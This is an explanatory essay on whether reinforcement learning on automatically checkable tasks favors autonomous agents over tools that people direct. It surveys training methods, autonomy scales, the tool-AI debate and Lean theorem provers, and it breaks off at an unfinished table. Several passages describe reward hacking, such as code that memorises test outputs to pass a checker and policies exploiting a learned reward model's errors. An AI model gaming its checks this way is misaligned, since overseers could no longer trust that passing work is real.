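# Checkable tasks and autonomous agents: does reinforcement learning favor agents over tools that people direct?

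## Background: reinforcement learning, checkable tasks and autonomy

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, at first used RL mainly to bring a model's answers closer to what people prefer. In 2025, RL on problems that can be checked automatically also spread through the industry. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the "de facto new major stage" of training in a year-end review that Simon Willison (2025) quoted.

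RL works best on checkable tasks, whose results someone can score easily and reliably, usually with a program. An example is a mathematics problem with a known answer. Advice to a minister on pension reform is mostly not checkable. Many writers conclude that RL therefore favors autonomous agents, which pursue a goal largely on their own, over tools that help people think and decide. Whether that follows depends on how the training works and on what "autonomous" means.

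### The training loop

The system under training is called a policy: a rule that gives, for any situation, the probability of each possible response. For a language model the situation is a prompt and the response is the text that the model produces. Training repeats three steps many thousands of times:

1. The policy attempts a task, usually several times over. Each complete attempt is a rollout.
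2. A person, a program or another model gives each rollout a number, the reward.
3. An algorithm slightly changes the model's internal parameters, so that rollouts like the high-scoring ones become more probable and rollouts like the low-scoring ones less so.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the quantity that this loop tries to maximize. It is the expected reward:

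$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from the distribution of training prompts $\rho$, and the policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reward for that response is $r(x, y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and responses, so $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, $J(\pi)$ is the share of answers that are right. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from the model they started with, which keeps training stable.

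The response $y$ may be one line of arithmetic or a long series of web searches and file edits. A system's horizon is the number of actions it takes before its attempt ends or a person steps in.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the loop in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each training step, its experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received 32 questions and answered each one 16 times, for a total of 512 rollouts. To score each answer, the algorithm took its reward, subtracted the average reward of the 16 answers to that question, and divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, and the scores don't indicate how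 to change the model. RL of this kind therefore needs tasks at which the model already succeeds some of the time.

The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. During this training it received only scores, with no human-written solutions to imitate.

### Scores from people and scores from programs

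The training loop is the same whatever produces the reward, but what the model learns depends on the reward. For example, an arithmetic task might be to work out how many rolls a baker has left after filling 12 boxes with 8 rolls each and then selling 30. The answer is 66.

In RL from human feedback, the older approach, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers can't afford to have people judge every rollout, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices and use its predictions as the reward. In the standard version that Liu and colleagues describe, only the gap between two responses' scores matters, and a gap of one point means that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. The reward model learns whatever influenced the raters' choices. If hurried raters prefer a friendly, well-laid-out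 response ending in 68 to a terse one ending in 66, friendliness and layout earn reward.

A checker is a program or procedure that scores the result directly. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly released models, named this way of training language models "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). For grade-school problems like the baker's, its checker extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the stored answer. A match earned 10 points and anything else earned 0. Under this rule, the terse response gets the higher score, but so would a response that reached 66 through two errors that cancelled out, since only the final number is checked.

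Suppose a coding task is to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. Human raters would read two candidate programs and choose one, and tidy comments might sway them. A checker instead runs the code on test cases. Given 3, 9 and 5, the function should return 5. Given 7, 7 and 2, the right output could be 7 or 2, and whoever wrote the tests had to decide which. That decision is part of the specification, the formal statement of what to build, and the checker doesn't test whether it is right. A program that merely stored the expected outputs for the test lists would also pass. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

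*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that a checker returns the same score every time, almost instantly and at almost no cost. A learned reward model, by contrast, is an approximation, and a policy trained heavily against it tends to exploit its errors. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for mathematics and coding. It did use one for general helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared in place of human raters. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of RL, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. On the arithmetic problems, the Tülu team got better results from the checker alone than from adding a reward model's scores to the checker's.

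The gains from a checker can be narrow, though. After RLVR, the smaller Tülu model's score on grade-school arithmetic rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, but its average over twelve benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Liu and colleagues note that checkable rewards usually measure quality narrowly and don't directly account for helpfulness, safety or tone, and they regard the two kinds of reward as complements. Open-ended help mostly has no checker. *What Broke & Why* recommends making a task checkable if at all possible, which gives developers a reason to choose some tasks over others. Verifier's law, a stronger generalization, holds that the easier a task's results are to check, the more easily AI can learn the task. Mathematics has an especially strict checker in the proof assistant, software that tests each step of a proof written in a formal language.

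### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person choosing, approving or correcting its steps. Kevin Feng and colleagues set out a widely used scale for it in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They name each level after the role it leaves to the user. To show how the levels differ, they take one agent with a fixed model and fixed tools and ask it at every level to research the use of generative AI in the United States.

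| Level | The user's role | How the research request goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes a report or completes code when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both edit a shared plan and divide the work. The user can take over any of the agent's tasks. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user which literature to explore and whether the references look reliable. |
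| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and turns to the user only for a password, a blocked step or a sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off, and nothing else. |

The distinction between consultant (level 3) and approver (level 4) is subtler than those between the other levels. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent would already have picked a format and would only ask the user to approve or reject it.

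Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability and the environment it operates in. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. Software that can only call a calculator still has high autonomy if it does so all day in the background without supervision.

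Another scale, from 2023, has autonomy rise as general capability improves, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales. The review also finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues accept that capability and environment influence autonomy. They propose a test in which the agent first runs alone, and a user then helps a little more in each round until the agent passes a set threshold. The least help it needs to pass would determine its level. A stronger model behind the same interface would probably need less help and so get a higher autonomy level.

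Products on the market give the design claim some support. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. A single product could run at level 1 in ordinary chat and at levels 3 to 5 in its "deep research" mode. Agents that operate a web browser ran at levels 4 and 5, and some gave the user no way to intervene once a task had begun. On business platforms, people often configured an agent step by step at level 1 or 2, then left it to run at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a change in a database. Nearly all of these products relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so developers can get quite different levels of autonomy from closely related models.

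That is evidence about choices developers make once they have a model. The index is based on public documentation and does not cover how training shaped the models, and the design claim applies to an agent whose capabilities are already fixed. Neither shows whether RL produces capabilities that suit some levels of autonomy better than others.

### Tools, agents and augmentation

Feng and colleagues use the word "agent" at all five levels, even for an assistant that waits for instructions. Other definitions are narrower. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for AI that plans, carries out tasks with several steps and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly stresses the pursuit of goals, often set by a user, with much less human help. An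 *autonomous agent* in this narrower sense pursues an assigned goal through many actions with little or no human direction, which corresponds roughly to levels 4 and 5.

A *human-directed tool* works on a question that a person sets, and the person decides how to use the result. Level 1 and much of level 2 fit this description, while level 3 falls somewhere between tool and autonomous agent. A *judgment-support tool* is a human-directed tool that produces advice, analysis or a forecast for someone's decision, such as a review of the evidence on iron supplements for a person deciding whether to take them. Software that solves an equation on request is also a human-directed tool, but it hardly supports judgment.

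*Augmentation* means using AI to make people more capable at a task, rather than to do the task without them. The idea is older than modern AI. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined it as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and to find solutions. He had in mind the problems of diplomats, executives and scientists, which might last twenty minutes or twenty years. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods. One of his examples was an imaginary typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones. It would be valuable because it let a writer hold and rework more complicated trains of thought.

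People who want AI to support human judgment have worried for some years about what training rewards. Ought, a research organization that built AI tools for reasoning, raised this concern in *The spectrum* (2022). Outcome data is plentiful for keeping people watching videos or persuading someone in a short conversation, but scarce or unobtainable for forecasts over decades, public policy and long-range planning. Ought wanted AI to help people find out what is true and make plans as much as it helps them pursue goals with quick feedback.

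Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a related distinction between building technology and understanding the world in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Building typically gives better feedback, because it is easier to tell whether a powerful technology works than whether a forecast about the danger of releasing it is correct. People might therefore end up with AI that serves their easy-to-measure goals well and their hard-to-measure ones badly. Society could then build technologies faster than it could work out which were wise to build.

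Some forms of judgment support are easier to check than others. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* attributes the strength of coding agents partly to how easy it is to tell whether code works, and it also counts forecasting accuracy as relatively easy to score. Conceptual work is harder to check because people are poor judges, in the moment, of whether an explanation has clarified something or merely satisfied them. Training on their approval could therefore produce persuasive answers instead of true ones.

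The disputed claim is that reinforcement learning favors autonomous agents over tools that support human judgment, because it improves AI most on checkable tasks, where a program can score the result. The objection is that whether a task is checkable is separate from how much people direct the system doing it, so an advantage on checkable tasks is not in itself an advantage for autonomous agents.

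## The argument that reinforcement learning favors autonomous agents

The argument that reinforcement learning (RL) favors autonomous agents has two sources. The first is a debate, mostly from the 2010s, over whether people could get the benefits of advanced AI from tools alone. That debate has little to do with checking answers. The second is a set of more recent explanations of why AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. Both often come with economic arguments for agents, which don't depend on RL.

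### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool, and that a tool would be much safer.

His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share a first step and differ in the second:

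1. Calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the existing data.
2. A tool reports that action to the user, with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. An agent carries the action out.

Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which version of step 2 to write. Karnofsky believed that the steps could be separated in practically all the software of the time. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

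One reply was that a system may need more data before it can score its options well, and that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool would treat its data as fixed, except perhaps for a few safe queries its programmers had allowed in advance. If more data would help, the tool would tell the user what to collect and why. People could gradually stop reviewing some of these proposals once they had seen the process work.

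Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, had already objected on different grounds, arguing that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". In his view, even a system that only answers questions has to choose what to learn and where to look among a vast number of possible answers. Karnofsky quoted this passage, which also appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about his argument. He found it vague and thought it didn't explain why a powerful search for answers couldn't run the way Google Maps does.

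### Why agents might also learn better

Gwern Branwen, who writes long online essays on AI and statistics, gives a much fuller explanation in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues that agents are better than tools at acting, which is mainly an economic advantage, and also better at learning and drawing inferences. This second advantage arises because the methods used to choose actions can also be used to choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next.

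A system that uses earlier results to choose its next test can need far fewer tests. Suppose it has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test reveals only whether the material melts at one temperature. If the system tests temperatures at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests to locate the melting point to within about a degree. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves that range, and 10 tests are enough. In general, the number of tests needed to reduce the error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range grows like $1/\varepsilon$ with random testing and like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with the selective method.

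Branwen takes this result from research on active learning, in which a program picks the examples it learns from. The result holds for an idealized problem. For adaptive statistical experiments, he cites possible gains of 50% or more over simple designs, which is useful but much smaller than the gain in the idealized problem.

On some tasks a passive learner would have almost nothing to learn from. A dataset of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, since a grip takes a long series of precise movements. An agent can try its best guess, learn from the result and try a better one. Branwen's other main example is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which also let it explore positions that never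 appeared in the human games.

Branwen counts choices at every level of a system as agency, even a translation program's choice of which words in a sentence to focus on. This definition is much broader than autonomy. Such a program still translates what a user gives it, so better internal choices also improve tools that people direct. His argument is more relevant to autonomy when the system chooses queries, experiments or moves, because a person could make or approve those choices instead. A researcher could easily approve ten melting tests, but nobody could approve every move in millions of games of Go.

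He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and an agent that does so is a tool. Everything a tool can do is therefore open to an agent too. If $\Pi_{\text{tool}}$ is the set of policies that only communicate and $\Pi_{\text{agent}}$ is the larger set that contains them, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} J(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} J(\pi)$$

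where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward, as before. Taking options away can't raise the maximum.

Branwen assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help, and that where they do help, its horizon is long enough for it to benefit from exploration. Both assumptions concern whether training finds the best policy, which the inequality doesn't cover. A larger set of policies is harder to search, so with limited data or computing power an agent could end up worse than a tool. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build, can take much more computation to train and may need more data. He still expects their advantage to grow as hardware and datasets improve.

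The proof also allows for a tie, and Branwen acknowledges that a reader could accept the proof and still think that agents and tools are equally intelligent. The proof applies to any reward, so if $J$ measured how well a person decides after talking to the system, the best policy in the larger set might be to give advice and wait. The proof does establish that a developer who rules out all other actions in advance gets a lower score whenever those actions would have raised it.

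### Tasks that AI can practice

More recent writers start with how a task is scored. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed verifier's law, the generalization that the easier a task's results are to check, the more easily AI learns the task. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many problems are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but hardly any time to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some ideas are far harder to check than to come up with. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

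Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He lists five conditions that make a task good for training:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Developers can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The scores rank solutions from better to worse, instead of only separating right from wrong.

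Wei argues that a neural network learns most when training can make many adjustments and each one carries a lot of information. As evidence, he says that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But he also notes that a benchmark that didn't meet the conditions would have struggled to become popular. This weakens the evidence because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

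People can also make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. How fast AI improves at a task may therefore depend partly on whether anyone has done this work.

In his November 2025 post *Verifiability*, Karpathy makes a similar argument about jobs. He suggests that in the 1980s, the best way to predict whether computers would take over a job was to ask whether someone could write down exact rules for it, as they could for bookkeeping. For current AI, he thinks it is better to ask whether a system can practice the job. Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so it can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each one.

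The first of these conditions adds to Wei's list, which is about finished solutions. It may be fairly clear whether a peace negotiation succeeded, but nobody can run the same negotiation 10,000 times from the same starting point. AI can still improve at tasks that fail Karpathy's conditions, either by imitating people or because skills carry over from other training. Karpathy considers both less dependable and says this is why creative and strategic work lags behind mathematics and code. His examples of checkable tasks also include maximizing the time people spend watching videos, which a platform can measure exactly whether or not viewers are glad they watched.

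Neither Wei nor Karpathy mentions autonomy in his conditions. Wei doesn't discuss agents or tools, and Karpathy writes about which tasks can be automated but doesn't say how much direction the resulting systems would need.

### Rewards from the world

Autonomy is much more prominent in the work of David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI should learn from the consequences of its own actions. They call it "prejudgement" when an expert rates something like a fitness plan before anyone has tried it. They think this limits what a system can achieve, because the system can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A *grounded* reward measures what happens after the system acts. People can still provide it, for example by eating a cake and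 reporting that it was tasty, rather than by rating the recipe.

Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then used RL to generate 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

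Silver and Sutton expect future systems to learn in this way from the wider world. These systems would pursue goals over months or years, run code, and operate telescopes or laboratory equipment. More autonomy means more experience, but Silver and Sutton acknowledge that it would also give people fewer chances to intervene. Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed round of about $1 billion, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

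Several of their examples, however, are advisers. A health assistant could earn reward from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. Silver and Sutton also propose letting the user steer the training. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network combines the relevant measurements into a reward. If the user is later dissatisfied, that feedback corrects the combination. No experiment supports this proposal, and such rewards would arrive slowly. A language tutor might wait months for one exam result. Such advice can earn a grounded reward without meeting Wei's second condition or Karpathy's requirement of many attempts.

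Forethought contrasts coding agents with tools for thinking whose output is harder to check. It expects most of these tools to become fairly useful anyway, because they can draw on the underlying model's generally good judgment. The lack of a reliable score matters more when developers try to make the tools excellent. Developers can use human judgment instead, but its relative cost rises as AI takes over the rest of the development work.

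The disadvantage may not be permanent. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that metrics tend to speed up progress on what they measure, mainly because they allow automated learning and partly because developers adopt them as targets. It suggests building benchmarks for neglected tools, such as AI that helps negotiators, and collecting examples of known mistakes for tools that help people avoid bad decisions. If that works, it would suggest that tools that support human judgment are behind partly because fewer people have invested in ways to score them.

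### The argument in full

None of these authors states the whole argument. Joined together, their points give the following reconstruction:

1. RL improves AI most at tasks whose results someone can score.
2. Checkable tasks are the cheapest to score reliably.
3. Checkable tasks are the tasks that autonomous agents perform.
4. Judgment support is hard to score.
5. Therefore, RL advances autonomous agents sooner than judgment-support tools.

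Wei and Karpathy accept the first two premises. Silver and Sutton accept the first, but they put less weight on easy-to-run checkers because they think the world offers plenty of other signals, from crop yields to exam results. Forethought and Ought partly accept the fourth, and Karpathy's view that strategic work lags also supports it. Forethought makes an exception for forecasting, and Silver and Sutton's health and language advisers would also be exceptions if their rewards proved practical.

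The third premise usually goes unstated. Forethought's explanation of the strength of coding agents, for example, is about code, and it would apply equally to a program that suggested one function at a time. Silver and Sutton come closest to defending the premise, since they think a system needs to act in the world to get the experience it learns from. Branwen's essay supports the conclusion without relying on checkability, because if "every sufficiently hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem", then agents should do better at judgment support as well. The objection that checkability and autonomy are separate targets the third premise.

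The argument needs only a weaker version of the premise, that the work people give to agents is checkable more often than the work of supporting judgment. Coding is a good example of checkable work. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, much as it did in training, and it can use tests like those that scored it in training to check whether a job is finished. An AI system that advises on pension reform gets no comparable signal in training or in use.

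The conclusion is about which kind of system improves first. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of one of his talks, Karpathy thinks that AI can eventually automate everything and that checkability mainly determines the order in which tasks are automated. Forethought thinks the order still matters. When AI is advancing quickly, a delay of a few months could mean that a dangerous capability arrives before the tools that would help people deal with it.

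### The economic argument

Agents could also get ahead for reasons unrelated to how RL works. In an April 2026 post that Willison quoted, Karpathy gave two reasons for the rapid progress of coding agents: tests provide a checkable reward, and coding is especially valuable to business customers, so AI companies assign the largest share of their staff to improving it. Coding agents are the most obvious evidence for the argument from RL, but their success alone isn't enough to tell how much each cause contributed.

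The economic half of Branwen's essay relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As one part of a process gets faster, the parts that remain slow take up a larger share of the total time. If a person's approval takes up half the time of a trading decision, even an instantaneous algorithm can only double the speed. Branwen also discusses "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly selected from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He expects people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse, although regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption.

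The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make a stronger claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that AI will mostly assist people in the short run. In the long run, they argue, systems that replace human labor will be so much more competitive that someone is bound to build them. In their example, a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a worker clean faster, but a worker still has to be in every room, while a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms at once.

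This prediction rests on a broader view that people have little control over which technologies appear. Inventors often have the same idea independently, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did with the telephone. Countries have restricted nuclear power, but they had coal and gas to use instead. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues think full automation will be just as hard to forgo. The argument does not depend on RL and would apply to any method of building sufficiently capable machines.

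The room-cleaning example suits jobs in which the customer wants only the result. It is less convincing when part of the job is deciding what result to want, as when a minister weighs the interests of pensioners against those of younger taxpayers. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which Branwen includes in his reading list, makes a broader economic argument that narrow tools will win despite the benefits of agency.

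Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* is a reply to Mechanize. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individual users, so both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. He argues that societies can steer technology, and his main example is renewable energy. Solar power couldn't compete with fossil fuels at first, but governments and investors supported it, and costs fell as production grew. Drago thinks augmentation could follow a similar path. People who fear losing their jobs to automation will pay for tools that keep them competitive, and with so many individual customers, the makers could improve these tools quickly. He admits that he can't guarantee success, but he wants this to start soon because people who have already lost their incomes won't be able to buy the tools.

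One of Drago's supporting points is now outdated. In late 2025, he wrote that augmentation was then more useful than automation, and cited Karpathy's description of existing agents as "slop". By February 2026, Karpathy had changed his assessment. In another post that Willison quoted, Karpathy wrote that coding agents had basically worked since December.

Many of the AI models in Drago's alternative would also be autonomous agents in the sense used here. He hopes for billions of models, each trained on one person's data and loyal to that person, that would complete tasks and trade information on their owners' behalf. Drago considers them augmentation because each one works for a particular person, who controls it and keeps the proceeds.

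## The objection that checkability and autonomy are separate properties

The reconstructed argument depends on its third premise, that checkable tasks are the tasks autonomous agents perform. According to the objection, this premise is mistaken because checkability and autonomy are separate properties. For example, a person can direct every step of a calculation whose answer is easy to check, and an agent can work alone for hours on a report that nobody knows how to score.

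The objection is a reconstruction, like the argument it answers. Its claim about autonomy comes from Feng and colleagues' paper. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls autonomy a design decision but doesn't discuss training rewards.

### What a checker scores

The reward $r(x, y)$ depends on the task $x$ and the result $y$. A checker may also need an answer key or a set of tests, but correctness itself depends only on the problem and the solution, as the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* points out. At least four things can therefore change while $r$ stays the same:

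- **The source of the task.** A mathematician can pose $x$, a developer can take it from a dataset, or a system can write it. In STP, one of the methods that Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) survey in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a model invents statements that are just barely within reach of the current prover, which then tries to prove them.
- **The horizon.** The system can produce $y$ in one go or after hundreds of actions.
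- **The permitted actions.** It may only be able to write text, or it may also search a library, run programs and edit files.
- **The use of the result.** A person can read $y$ and throw it away, or software can put it into effect immediately.

In the expected reward $J(\pi)$, the checker provides only the reward $r$. The developer chooses the task distribution $\rho$, how long the policy $\pi$ may run, and what it may do. The formula leaves out what happens to $y$ after scoring. But the developer's choices affect what the model learns. For example, a model that can't search a library during training has no chance to learn when a search is worthwhile.

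Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of training. In single-step training, the model receives a prompt and gives one response, and the attempt ends. In what they call agentic RL, the model acts, observes what happened and acts again, for $T$ steps. The two objectives are:

$$J_{\text{single}} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[\,r(a)\,] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{agentic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

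On the left, $a$ is the whole response. On the right, $\tau$ is the full sequence of situations and actions, and $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A checker can provide the reward in both cases. If it scores only the final result, every term of the sum except the last is zero, and the sum becomes $\gamma^{T-1} r(x, y)$. Without a discount, a correct result is worth the same after one step as after a thousand. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a correct result after 28 steps is worth about 0.76 times as much as one after a single step, so the discount slightly favors shorter attempts.

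Zhang and colleagues write that agentic RL makes language models into autonomous decision-makers, meaning that the model chooses its own actions during an attempt. But what it observes between actions can include messages from a user, so a person may be involved throughout. For example, an AI language tutor that asks a pupil ten questions takes ten steps in the mathematical sense, but it has to wait for the pupil's answer after each question.

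### One proof checker, three products

Lean, a proof assistant, can provide the reward for training three quite different products. Suppose someone wants to prove that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$. The expression factors into $(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$, the product of three consecutive numbers. At least one is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 2 and 3, and therefore by 6.

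A mathematician using a step suggester types the theorem into Lean and asks what to do next. The system reads the current goal and the known facts, then proposes factoring the expression. The mathematician can accept the step or try another.

In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model, BFS-Prover-V2, to propose such steps. A step earned a reward of 1 if it was part of a successful proof and 0 otherwise. To find successful proofs, the team ran about 10 million automated searches in each round of training, on about 3 million problems that software had translated into Lean. They describe the result as a "genuine Lean copilot", and their project page, *BFS-Prover-V2*, explains how to run a small version on a laptop.

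**A prover that works on request.** The mathematician decides to split the theorem into two lemmas, or intermediate results, and asks the system to prove that $n^3 - n$ is even. The system returns a whole proof, which Lean accepts or rejects. Reservoir's *LLMLean* page describes a code editor add-on with one command that suggests a step and another that tries to complete the proof. If Lean accepts the completed proof, the user can insert it with a click.

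The reward for this kind of prover can be very simple. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a system from the Chinese technology company ByteDance that received a reward of 1 for proving the statement and 0 otherwise, along with a penalty meant to encourage it to write lemmas before the main proof.

Lean can also score the individual steps of a complete proof. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, add the following score for the $k$-th step $T_k$ of a proof $Y$:

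$$\varphi(Y, T_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Lean accepts } Y \\ d_1 & \text{if } Y \text{ fails and } T_k \text{ comes before the first error} \\ d_2 & \text{if } Y \text{ fails and } T_k \text{ is the first error or comes after it} \end{cases}$$

The developer sets the constants $d_1$ and $d_2$. If a five-step proof goes wrong at the third step, the first two steps score $d_1$ and the other three score $d_2$. This training raised one model's success rate from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, when the model had 64 attempts at each problem. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the rate stayed at about 19%.

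A step can pass Lean's check without being useful. Rewriting $n^3 - n$ as $n^3 - n + 5 - 5$ is valid but gets no closer to a proof. This is why Xin and colleagues had to search for complete proofs to find out which steps were worth suggesting.

**The agent chooses its own lemmas.** The mathematician now supplies only the theorem. The agent decides to prove divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately, searches Lean's library for a fact that combines them, and continues until Lean accepts the whole proof or the agent runs out of attempts. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a later ByteDance system that works this way. It received a reward of +1 for a complete proof and −1 otherwise. It could make up to 28 tool calls per attempt, and its tools included Lean, a search engine for Lean's library, and Python.

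During RL training, this agent's success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls per proof fell from about 15 to 10. One would expect this if the reward depends on the result and not on how long the agent runs.

For harder theorems, ByteDance added a model that outlines a proof as a list of lemmas. Lean could confirm that the theorem followed from the lemmas, but not that they were a sensible way to divide the work. Another AI model therefore judged whether the lemmas were true and whether they made the problem easier. An outline earned a positive reward only if it had at least three lemmas, passed Lean's check and scored at least 0.7 with the AI judge. The combined system solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates, within nine hours. Lean checked the finished proofs, but its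 checks alone were not enough to train the model that wrote the outlines.

The same model can also be used in more than one product. Xin and colleagues put BFS-Prover-V2 into an automated system where a general-purpose model divides a theorem into smaller goals and several copies of the prover work on them. This raised the success rate on miniF2F from 86.1% to 95.08%. The prover does much the same job whether the request comes from a mathematician or from another model. Feng and colleagues allow for this by counting AI systems among an agent's possible users.

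According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the earliest machine learning interfaces for Lean let a program inspect an unfinished proof and test possible steps, and developers used the same interfaces both to train autonomous provers and to assist people.

The example supports the objection but also reveals a weakness. Nobody directed the 10 million searches behind the step suggester, and its reward depended on whether the software could finish the proof, not on whether a mathematician found the suggestion helpful. These can differ. In *BFS-Prover-V2*, a forum thread that Ivan Eric started in 2025, Lean user Kim Morrison tried the suggester on a theorem about sets. The first suggestion was good, but at the next step the system reported no valid suggestions. This is only one trial, but such results matter to people using the tool.

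### Systems in all four combinations

If checkability and autonomy are separate properties, real systems should exist with every combination of them. The table gives two examples of each combination and lists a task for each example, because the same product can belong in different cells depending on the task.

| | People direct the system | The system works autonomously |
|---|---|---|
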